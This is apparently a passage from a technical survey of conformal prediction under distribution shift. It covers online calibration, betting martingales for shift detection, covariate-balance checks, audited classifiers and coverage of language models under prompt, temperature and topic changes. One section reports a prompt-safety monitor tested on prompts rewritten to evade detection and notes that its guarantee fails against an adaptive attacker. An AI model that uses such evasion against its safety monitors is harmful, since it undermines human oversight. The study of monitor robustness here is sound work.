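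3. If the result exceeds a set limit for any block, start again with a round of 3 steps, keeping the current threshold until new scores are available.

Checking every block matters because drift in alternating directions can cancel out over a long block but still be visible in a shorter one.

If the distribution of the scores changes abruptly N times in T steps, the average gap is at most about √((N + 1)/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For three changes in 10,000 steps, this is 2 percentage points.

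Gradual drift is harder. If the distribution moves by d per step in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a threshold based on the last n scores has a sampling error of about 1/√n and a drift error of about dn. Both equal d^(1/3) when n = d^(−2/3). With d = 0.0001, this means using about 460 scores, with an average gap of roughly 5 percentage points. Waiting longer does not reduce the gap if the drift continues. Liang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, no method that sets thresholds from past scores can improve on these rates in the worst case.

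The limit used in the proof makes the drift detector too insensitive for most applications. The detector cannot signal a change before about step 17,000, even if every prediction set misses the true value. A practical version needs a lower limit.

The method's guarantee does not hold for arbitrary sequences. It requires the data to be independent over time, although their distribution may change. This excludes series with strongly correlated errors, such as those that Zaffran and colleagues simulated. A second version lets the model learn from the stream, but replacing one of the model's m training examples must change its predictions by at most a constant divided by m.

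### When observing a label means giving up a prediction

All these methods learn the true label after every prediction. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study systems that at each step can return a prediction set or request the label, but not both. For example, a cheap monitor might classify the safety risk of a prompt to a language model or pass the prompt to a human, and only the human's answer reveals the true label.

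Their method, OCPQ, requests the label on a randomly chosen share T^(−1/3) of steps. On the others, it draws a threshold m from a fixed grid between 0 and 1 and outputs the set of labels whose probability is within m of the highest. It favours thresholds with a high estimated reward, which is 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. The user chooses β, whose role is similar to that of the coverage target. From each requested label, the method computes the reward every threshold would have received on that step, then scales up these rewards to account for the steps without labels.

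The reward links regret to coverage. Setting m = 1 returns every label and always earns β, so the best fixed threshold earns at least β per step. No step earns more than 1 and missed answers earn nothing, so average coverage is at least β minus the average regret. This gives expected coverage of at least

β − (2√(log M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where M is the number of thresholds in the grid and coverage counts label requests as misses. With β = 0.9 and 32 thresholds, the guarantee is only 67% for 8,584 steps and 85% for a million.

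Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade detection, with 14 possible labels. The underlying classifier was 79% accurate on the ordinary prompts and 59% accurate on the rewritten ones. On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, increasing the grid from 8 to 64 thresholds reduced the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99, but also reduced coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. Adaptive conformal inference gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest considering that it received every label and OCPQ received only about 5% of them.

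OCPQ limits undercoverage, both in expectation and with high probability, but it gives up the two-sided guarantee, so it does not prevent sets from being larger than necessary. It also assumes that the data stream is fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore holds if an attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm when preparing the prompts, but not if the attacker adjusts later prompts in response to the monitor's earlier decisions.

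## Testing for shift and auditing with target labels

Except for the long-run guarantees for arbitrary sequences, the guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about how the target relates to the calibration data, and an assumption that held at deployment can fail later. Whether a user can detect this depends on the labels available. A user who keeps receiving true answers can test for change continuously, while one who receives only inputs can check for changes in the inputs but not in the answers. With a small labelled sample from the target, the user can measure coverage directly and set a new threshold.

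### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running bet that the data are not exchangeable. Each new example with a known answer first gets a conformal p-value. When there are no ties, this is

p = (number of earlier scores above the new one + u) / (number of scores, including the new one),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the new score is the third highest of 100, for example, p lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

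The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by f(p), where f is a non-negative function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. If p is uniform, the expected wealth stays the same, so the process is a martingale. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting test for weighted losses, then limits the probability of ever reaching a wealth of c to 1/c. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often the user checks.

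*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the functions f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1. Setting ε = −1 gives the factor 1.5 − p and bets on small p-values, which occur when scores have risen.

| Example | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.52 |

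The factor never exceeds 1.5, so the wealth takes at least eight steps to reach 20. If a shift moves every new score into the upper half of the old ones, the wealth grows by about 24% per step and passes 20 after about 14 steps.

The bettor may adjust the bets based on earlier p-values, but not on the raw data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a process that uses the full data and is a martingale under exchangeability must stay constant, so it could never accumulate evidence.

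### Alarms that come late

While the data are stable, this bet typically loses about 4.4% of its wealth per step. After 1,000 stable steps, the wealth is around 10⁻²⁰, and the shift that took 14 steps to detect now takes about 220, even if the wealth grows just as fast. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least 9% of that time.

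They instead start a new bet at every step, each with a small share of the initial unit. The stakes add up to one unit, so the limit on false alarms still holds. If the shares are proportional to k^(−1.1) for step k, the bet that starts just after step 1,000 has a stake of about 0.00005, and its value passes 20 after about 60 steps. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation where the mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay was up to about 350 times shorter than with a single bet.

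These results assume independent observations and a single change. New scores join the comparison pool, so the p-values become nearly uniform again long after a change, and a monitor that missed the change early may never detect it.

### Alarms without lost coverage

An alarm is evidence against exchangeability, which can fail without any loss of coverage. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that repeatedly forecasts the next 96 values of a series. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so their scores are strongly correlated even if the model is exactly right. With an alarm threshold of 20, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the false-alarm guarantee for the exactly correct model. They also found that a model that keeps learning can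 adapt to a lasting change, so that a monitor of its errors misses the change, while the errors of a frozen copy still show it.

Tests can also raise unnecessary alarms about covariate shift that the user has already corrected for. Prinster and colleagues avoid these alarms by using importance weights in the p-value. In the earlier example, there are nine calibration scores from 1 to 9, the lowest six with weight 0.5 and the highest three with weight 2. Suppose a new input of weight 2 has a score of 7.5, so two calibration scores lie above it. With u = 0.5, its ordinary p-value is 2.5/10 = 0.25. The two higher scores have a total weight of 4 out of 11, so the weighted p-value is (4 + 0.5 × 2)/11 ≈ 0.45. The bet above would multiply the wealth by 1.25 with the ordinary p-value but only 1.05 with the weighted one, because high scores are less surprising in the target.

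If the weights are correct and the distribution of the answer given the input has not changed, the weighted p-values are again independent and uniform, and Ville's inequality applies. An alarm is therefore evidence that one of these two conditions fails. (The original theorem omitted a condition, since added, that each new example may depend on earlier values but not on their order. Covariate shift with fixed weights satisfies it.)

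WATCH also runs an ordinary martingale on the inputs alone. When this input monitor detects a change, the system starts estimating weights with a classifier. If the main monitor later raises an alarm as well, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the diagnosis is a change in the relation between inputs and answers. This diagnosis can be wrong because the input monitor may have missed a covariate shift.

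In a test on medical expenditure data, an input shift after 500 of 3,000 examples raised the coverage of ordinary prediction sets above 90%. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not, and the weighted intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage. On CIFAR-10 images, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate brightness changes but did when 70% of the images had the most severe change.

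Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and answers and counted how many examples it took to raise an alarm. They compared WATCH with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that test directly whether miscoverage has risen. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, false alarms are allowed, but the average number of examples before one must be at least 20,000.

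| Dataset | Weighted martingale (1%) | Direct test (1%) | Weighted martingale (20,000) | Direct test (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times faster under the strict limit, but under the looser one it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data. The direct tests also check for something narrower, which may be what matters to a user who would ignore a harmless shift.

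### Confirming that the weights balance the inputs

Martingales treat the absence of a shift as the default and look for evidence against it. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, reverses the burden of proof. The user may not use a set of weights until unlabelled target inputs have confirmed that they work:

1. Before monitoring starts, fix the weights, a list of functions of the input and a tolerance for each function. For a hospital, the functions might include age and an indicator for patients over 80.
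2. Compute the weighted average of each function over the source.
3. After each new target input, update a confidence interval for each function's average in the target. The intervals are wide enough to be correct for all functions and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Confirm the weights once every interval lies entirely within the tolerance of the weighted source average.

If a function is out of tolerance, its true target average lies outside the permitted band, so an interval that contains this average cannot lie entirely inside the band. A false confirmation therefore requires some interval to miss its true average, which happens with probability at most δ no matter when the user stops.

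With five functions with values between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, confirming the weights with the simplest intervals takes about 4,500 target inputs, even if the observed averages match perfectly. If the source averages are also estimates, the target average must be close to every plausible value of the source average, and the error probability of the source intervals adds to δ. In a simulation with 200 source examples and weights that were out of tolerance, this rule never confirmed the weights, while a rule that required the target average to be close to only one plausible value wrongly confirmed them in 38% of runs.

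In another simulation, the procedure failed to confirm correct weights within 1,200 inputs in 9% of runs, so unconfirmed weights may still be correct. Confirmation covers only the functions on the list. Weights that corrected 5 of 20 variables were confirmed in every run when the list contained only those five, and in no run when it contained all 20.

The most important function for conformal prediction is the probability, given the input, that the score is at or below the threshold. If its weighted source average is within 0.02 of its target average, the remaining imbalance lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points. A user can estimate this function from source labels, but errors in the estimate can lower coverage further.

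### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Choi's procedure assumes that the distribution of the answer given the input has not changed, and no amount of unlabelled data can verify this. If two targets differ only in their answers, any test based on the inputs raises an alarm equally often for both. In the two-hospital example, the procedure would eventually confirm the blood-test weights, although they leave coverage at only 82%.

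Even with labels, a conformal martingale can miss a shift, because it uses the data only through the scores. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example in which an input and its answer are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the score depends on the true density of the answer given the input. When the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the martingale's wealth grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to (20, 10) instead, the p-values stayed uniform, so no conformal martingale based on this score could have detected the change.

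Coverage did not drop in the second case because the relation between input and answer had not changed. An undetectable shift can still be harmful, though. Uniform p-values imply correct coverage on average, but misses could move from one group of patients to another without changing the overall distribution of scores.

### How many target labels a check needs

Failing to detect a loss of coverage does not show that there is none. Suppose a user tests a threshold intended to give 90% coverage on 50 labelled target examples and finds five misses. The observed miscoverage rate is exactly the intended 10%, so no test would detect a loss of coverage. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miscoverage is nearly 20%.

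A direct PAC check passes only if this upper bound is at most 10%. The table gives the number of misses the check allows and the probability that it passes when the true miscoverage is 5%.

| Target labels | Misses allowed | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% |

If the true miscoverage is 8%, the check needs about 1,300 labels to have an 80% chance of passing. If it is exactly 10%, the check passes at most 5% of the time no matter how many labels are used, so failing the check is not evidence of a shift.

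Recalibrating on the same labels is usually a better use of them, and it requires no assumptions about the shift. As with any calibration set, a marginal guarantee at α = 0.1 requires at least nine labels, and a PAC guarantee at the same α with δ = 0.05 requires at least 29. Prediction sets are larger when labels are scarce, since the PAC threshold has an average coverage of 96.7% with 29 labels and 93.3% with 179. The labelled examples must be a random sample from the target, so the guarantees do not apply if, for instance, a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients who seem ill.

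### Auditing the model

Recalibration controls only average coverage, and after a shift the misses may be concentrated on inputs where the model no longer works. Suppose there are five possible labels and the model still predicts the correct one for 90% of target inputs, while the labels of the other 10% have become uniformly random. Sets that contain only the model's top label then have 92% coverage overall but 20% on the difficult inputs. Reaching 90% coverage on the difficult inputs would take 4.5 labels per set on average.

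Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the target labels to learn where the model fails:

1. Randomly split the labelled target sample into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the model's top label is correct for each example. Train an audit model r̂(x) to predict the probability that it is, using the input and signals such as the original model's confidence.
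3. Give the top label the probability r̂(x) and divide the rest among the other labels, for example in proportion to their original probabilities.
4. Calibrate on the second part by ordinary split conformal prediction, with scores based on the new probabilities.

A model might give three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, while the audit model estimates that the top label is right half the time. The new probabilities are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the set is likely to include the second label as well.

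Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α however bad the audit model is, because the second part of the sample is exchangeable with the test example. But this version doesn't guarantee coverage on the difficult inputs.

A second version does so for groups defined by the audit model. It keeps the original scores but lets the threshold depend on whether r̂(x) is above or below each of several cut-offs, such as 0.5 and 0.7. It fits these thresholds by quantile regression, repeating the fit for each candidate label. Coverage is then at least 1 − α on both sides of every cut-off. For groups defined by the model's true reliability, the guarantee weakens by

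(1 + α) × (share of inputs the audit model puts on the wrong side) / (size of the group).

If the unreliable group is 10% of the target and the audit model misplaces 1% of all inputs, the possible loss for α = 0.1 is 11 percentage points. The guarantee for a small group can therefore be weak even when the audit model is fairly accurate.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on a simulation like the five-label example, with 200 to 5,000 target labels. All methods reached 90% coverage overall. Plain recalibration gave the smallest sets but fell well short of 90% on the difficult inputs. Retraining the model on the target labels improved coverage on those inputs but gave larger sets, and with few labels the sets were about as large for easy inputs as for difficult ones. The audited methods improved coverage on the difficult inputs and kept the sets small elsewhere. Results were similar for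 tumour images when 10% came from a new hospital, and for CIFAR-10 when 10% of the images had greatly altered contrast.

The simulation suits an audit model because a single input variable determines which labels are random. If errors were spread evenly over the inputs, the audit model would have nothing to find. Auditing also leaves fewer labels for calibration. Splitting 200 labels equally between the two raises the standard deviation of coverage between calibration samples from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Plain recalibration therefore seems preferable when labels are very scarce or only average coverage matters, and auditing when there are a few hundred labels and reason to think the model fails on a recognisable kind of input. Both guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the labels, so a further shift requires new labels.

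## How the methods fare on natural shifts and language models

Most experiments described so far created a shift by resampling data or adding noise, often in a way that matched the method's assumptions. Some recent studies instead test shifts that arise when people use models. They apply a model to conditions its data didn't cover, change its prompts or settings after calibration, or give it harder questions.

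### Engineering models beyond their data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 ways of constructing 95% prediction intervals on seven public datasets. For most datasets they chose a physical variable along which engineers might use a model beyond its data, such as the age of a concrete sample or the speed of a ship. They tested each method at three grades of shift:

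1. With no shift, the test data are a random part of the source.
2. Under soft shift, examples with high values of the variable are more likely to go into the target, but source and target both cover the full range.
3. Under hard shift, the target lies entirely beyond a cut-off. For example, the models learn from concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete.

Two datasets have a different kind of hard shift, in which the inputs overlap but their relation to the answer changes. One comes from simulated turbofan engines that develop a new type of fault. The other comes from an air-quality sensor in an Italian city, with data from before December 2004 as the source and data from the following winter as the target. The sensor dataset is the benchmark's only field deployment over time. The soft shift is artificial, and on five datasets it satisfies the covariate-shift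 assumption exactly.

The methods included Gaussian processes, neural networks, decision trees and four conformal methods, all tuned on source data only. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) uses the quantile-based score of Lei and Candès, and weighted CQR adds importance weights from a classifier. The table shows average coverage for seven of the methods. Width is a percentage of the range of answers in the dataset.

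| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
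| Weighted CQR, where finite | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval covered an average of 46% of answers on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two. Tree-based models failed because they predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. In a heating dataset, the source buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25%, and the target buildings had 40%. Two tree-based models predicted the same average heating load at 40% as at 25%, 22.8 kWh/m², but the observed average at 40% was 25.4. Tree-based intervals covered only 2–4% of the answers, with or without conformal calibration. Calibration barely helped because it widened the intervals based on the errors seen at lower glazing ratios.

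Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, and a modelling choice called the kernel determines by how much. With the default kernel, the conformal version covered 100% of answers on the ship dataset and 25% on the heating dataset. With kernels tuned on source data, it covered 54% and 72%, respectively. Source data contain no information about the region beyond them, so tuning changed coverage there more or less at random.

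### Where weighting helped

Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval from weighted CQR as an abstention. The table shows how often the method abstained and the coverage of its finite intervals.

| Dataset | Soft: effective sample size | Soft: abstained | Soft: coverage | Hard: abstained | Hard: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Building heating | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
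| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine decay | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Turbofan engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Weighting worked well under soft shift when the effective sample size was above 100, abstaining on at most 1% of cases with coverage close to 95%. With small samples it abstained often, as expected, since a finite 95% threshold requires 19 calibration examples even with equal weights. Lawal and colleagues also ran the method with the exact weights, which they knew because they had built the shift themselves. It abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with the estimated ones, so errors in the estimated weights did not cause the frequent abstention.

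Under hard shift, abstaining by giving an infinite interval was usually the right response, but the few finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for about eight cases per run, and a third of these missed the true value. Coverage was still 99% when infinite intervals were counted as covering the truth, as they are in the formal guarantee. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the abstention rate and the coverage of the finite intervals.

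Good coverage on the turbofan and air-quality data was partly luck, because weighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in how they relate to the answer. Unweighted CQR covered 86–93% of air-quality readings in each month from December to March. A Gaussian process covered 69–74%, although it had covered at least 93% of held-out readings from before December.

Coverage can also fall without any shift, as it did on the turbofan data. Split conformal prediction covered 90% of readings from new engines when the calibration rows came from engines whose other rows were used to train the model. It covered 96% when whole engines were set aside for calibration. The first method underestimates the error on new engines because a model predicts more accurately on engines it has partly trained on.

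### What a guarantee covers in free text

A language model can produce too many different texts to check each one against a threshold. For questions with short answers, one can instead sample many answers and build the prediction set from those. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets during training to decide how many samples each question needs. Its nonconformity score for an answer is the share of samples that gave a more common answer, plus a random fraction of the answer's own share.

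Suppose 16 of 32 samples give the answer 18, eight give 20, four give 17 and the other four are all different. Leaving out the random part, the scores of the three most common answers are 0, 0.5 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the set contains 18 and 20. An answer that never appears has a score of 1. If the samples miss the correct answer on 30% of questions, coverage therefore cannot exceed 70% unless the threshold is 1, and then the set contains every possible answer.

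For longer texts, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a method in 2024 that removes doubtful claims. It splits each response into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The nonconformity score of a response is the highest confidence among its false claims. The conformal threshold is a quantile of these scores, and the method deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below it. With α = 0.1, everything left in a new response is correct with probability at least 90%. A response with no claims left also counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that anything useful remains.

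A third option is to let the model abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. One must specify whether the threshold limits wrong answers as a share of all questions or as a share of the questions answered. If a model answers 40% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, 12.5% of its answers are wrong.

### Why calibration questions rarely match

Calibration requires questions with known answers, so developers often take them from benchmarks. Users ask about other topics and phrase their questions differently. The scores also depend on how the system produces its answers, so they can change even when the questions stay the same.

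In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the numerical precision of the model's weights and the temperature, two settings that operators often change after calibration. Lowering the temperature makes the model's probabilities more extreme. For example, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, it gives them 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. A prediction set that includes every answer with a probability of at least 10% then loses the second answer, even though the question and the model are the same.

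The experiments covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using three levels of precision and four temperatures. The table shows average coverage when the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 90%.

| Benchmark | Same settings for calibration | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
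| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The effect differed between models and was sometimes reversed, so no fixed adjustment can correct it. If the deployment settings are known, calibrating with them solves the problem. Otherwise, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating a threshold for each possible combination of settings and using the highest. This guarantees coverage under every combination tested, but makes the prediction sets larger. Pooling the calibration data from all combinations is not enough, and gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

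Rewording the instructions can have a similar effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated an abstention threshold to keep risk at or below 0.10 and then changed the prompt template. The risk was 0.078 with a more formal wording, but 0.203 with a template that asked the model to reason step by step. Recalibrating with that template reduced the risk to 0.067.

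Labelled data from another model can also be misleading. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) filtered claims written by a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using a threshold calibrated on claims from GPT-4. It concluded that the filtering is not robust to this mismatch.

### Weighting prompts by similarity

When the topics differ, one can try to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

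1. Convert each question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Estimate each calibration question's importance weight with a classifier, using unlabelled target questions.
3. Compute the weighted threshold, but replace the new question's own weight with the largest calibration weight.

The third step departs from weighted conformal prediction. Without it, a new question's weight could be very large and its prediction set infinite, because a classifier can easily tell law questions from physics questions. With the replacement, the threshold at α = 0.1 is always finite if the effective sample size is at least 81, and always infinite if it is below 9. However, correct weights no longer guarantee 90% coverage. As for fixed weights under drift, coverage is at least 90% minus a weighted sum of total variation distances, which are unknown without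 target answers.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, using 16 open models and 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and left far fewer pairs with low coverage, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

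Coverage rose most on the pairs where standard conformal prediction did worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, but raising the threshold by the same amount for every pair would probably produce a similar pattern, because coverage already above 90% has little room to rise. A comparison with unweighted sets of the same average size would show how much the weights contribute.

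Results on prompt streams suggest that similarity weights add little when labels arrive quickly, although they spare the user from choosing a window length. *PromptShift-CRC* combines these weights with the online update of adaptive conformal inference, and compares this combination with the same update applied to a short window of recent prompts. After a shift, the two methods' violation rates differed by at most 0.55 percentage points on average when their thresholds were equally tight. Gibbs and Candès's method, which runs several step sizes in parallel, did as well or better in most settings. Lin and colleagues' method is for cases with no target labels.

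### From school mathematics to graduate science

Fayyazi and colleagues tested a language model and compared the measured coverage with a theoretical lower bound, which is rarely done. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and calibrated it on 200 such problems with α = 0.12. They then tested the resulting threshold on three other benchmarks. The most distant was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

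If the calibration and test distributions are a total variation distance d apart, the paper's bound on coverage is

1 − α − d − 1/(m + 1),

which is 87.5% minus the distance when m = 200.

| Test set | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

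Coverage was above the bound on every test set, which Fayyazi and colleagues take as confirmation that the thresholds are robust. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the distance between the benchmarks. They estimated it from how often the model solved the questions, how much its response length varied, and how many words the questions shared with the calibration problems. These features leave out most of the text, so the true distance is at least as large as the distance between the features.

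The distance between GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond is probably much larger than 0.29. At 0.29, even the best possible classifier could tell a GSM8K problem from a GPQA-Diamond question only 64.5% of the time, given equal numbers of each. Anyone who reads the questions could do so almost every time, so the true distance is close to 1. The bound is already zero at 0.875, so for the full distributions the theorem guarantees nothing on GPQA-Diamond.

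The bound would also hold with the distance between the two score distributions, which may be much smaller. Coverage fell by 17.5 points, so this distance is at least about 0.175 and could be 0.29. However, the features do not determine the scores, and computing the scores requires the correct answers, which a user could use to measure coverage directly. One of the features, the solve rate, also requires correct answers, so a developer with only unlabelled questions could not repeat the estimate.

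The coverage figure for GPQA-Diamond itself needs confirmation. The paper sets α to 0.05 plus the share of questions for which 32 samples contain no correct answer. The initial α for calibration on GPQA-Diamond was 0.48, which implies that the model initially found the correct answer to 57% of the questions. Coverage therefore could not exceed 57% with any threshold below 1. The model in the table had trained on GSM8K, but training on school mathematics seems unlikely to have raised this limit to 70%.

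### What an evaluator can say about deployment

Results like these describe coverage under the conditions tested. An evaluator can say that, with a given model, prompt and temperature, a threshold had 88% coverage on one kind of question and 70% on another. If users ask equal numbers of both, and their questions resemble the tested ones, coverage in deployment should be about 79%. If 20% of their questions are of an untested kind, and the rest are split equally between the tested kinds, coverage could be anywhere from 63% to 83%. Narrowing that range requires labels for some of the untested questions or an assumption about them.

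For systems that can abstain, the available data may not support any useful guarantee. The method in *Certify or Refuse* issues a certificate only if it can confirm that the system meets both an error limit and a minimum share of questions answered. Without the second requirement, a system could meet the first by answering almost nothing. When the labelled questions were about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) and the target questions were about news stories (NewsQA), the method issued no certificate. A later analysis suggested that the model could not answer enough news questions at the required error rate.

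Refusals can also result from uncertainty about the weights. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued a certificate in 583 with the true weights but in only eight with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong.

### When the system changes its own data

All of this assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the threshold, which may be false once people or machines react to the system. If a model starts to refuse certain requests, users may rephrase them or stop asking. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies coverage in such "performative" settings. Its goal is coverage at a stable point, where the deployed model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. It also quantifies how much extra data this feedback makes necessary for a given accuracy. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends risk control to the same problem.

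*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) calibrates safety margins for teams of robots. A larger margin changes the robots' paths, which changes the errors used to set the margin. The method assumes a limit on how much a change of margin can raise the scores, and adds that limit to the threshold.

Suppose a team operates with a margin of 0.4 metres, the calibration threshold from its missions is 0.5, and every increase in the margin raises the scores by at most half as much. A margin of 0.5 might be too small, because the scores could rise by 0.05, which would raise the threshold to 0.55. A margin of 0.6 is enough, because the increase of 0.2 raises the scores by at most 0.1, which keeps the threshold at or below 0.6. If the scores could rise by as much as the margin, no margin would be large enough.

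If the margin were instead recalibrated after each round of missions without this allowance, and the scores rose by the full amount, the margins would be 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6. Each would be too small for the scores that result from using it. With the allowance, Cherenson and Panagou obtain a PAC guarantee for each new margin if the missions are independent and the limit on the scores is correct.

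For robots, one can derive such a limit from the equations of motion. No comparable equations describe how people respond to a language model, so a limit on their reaction would be a guess. The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference doesn't need such a limit, but it requires the true answers. A system that refuses a request may never receive feedback on whether its answer would have been correct.
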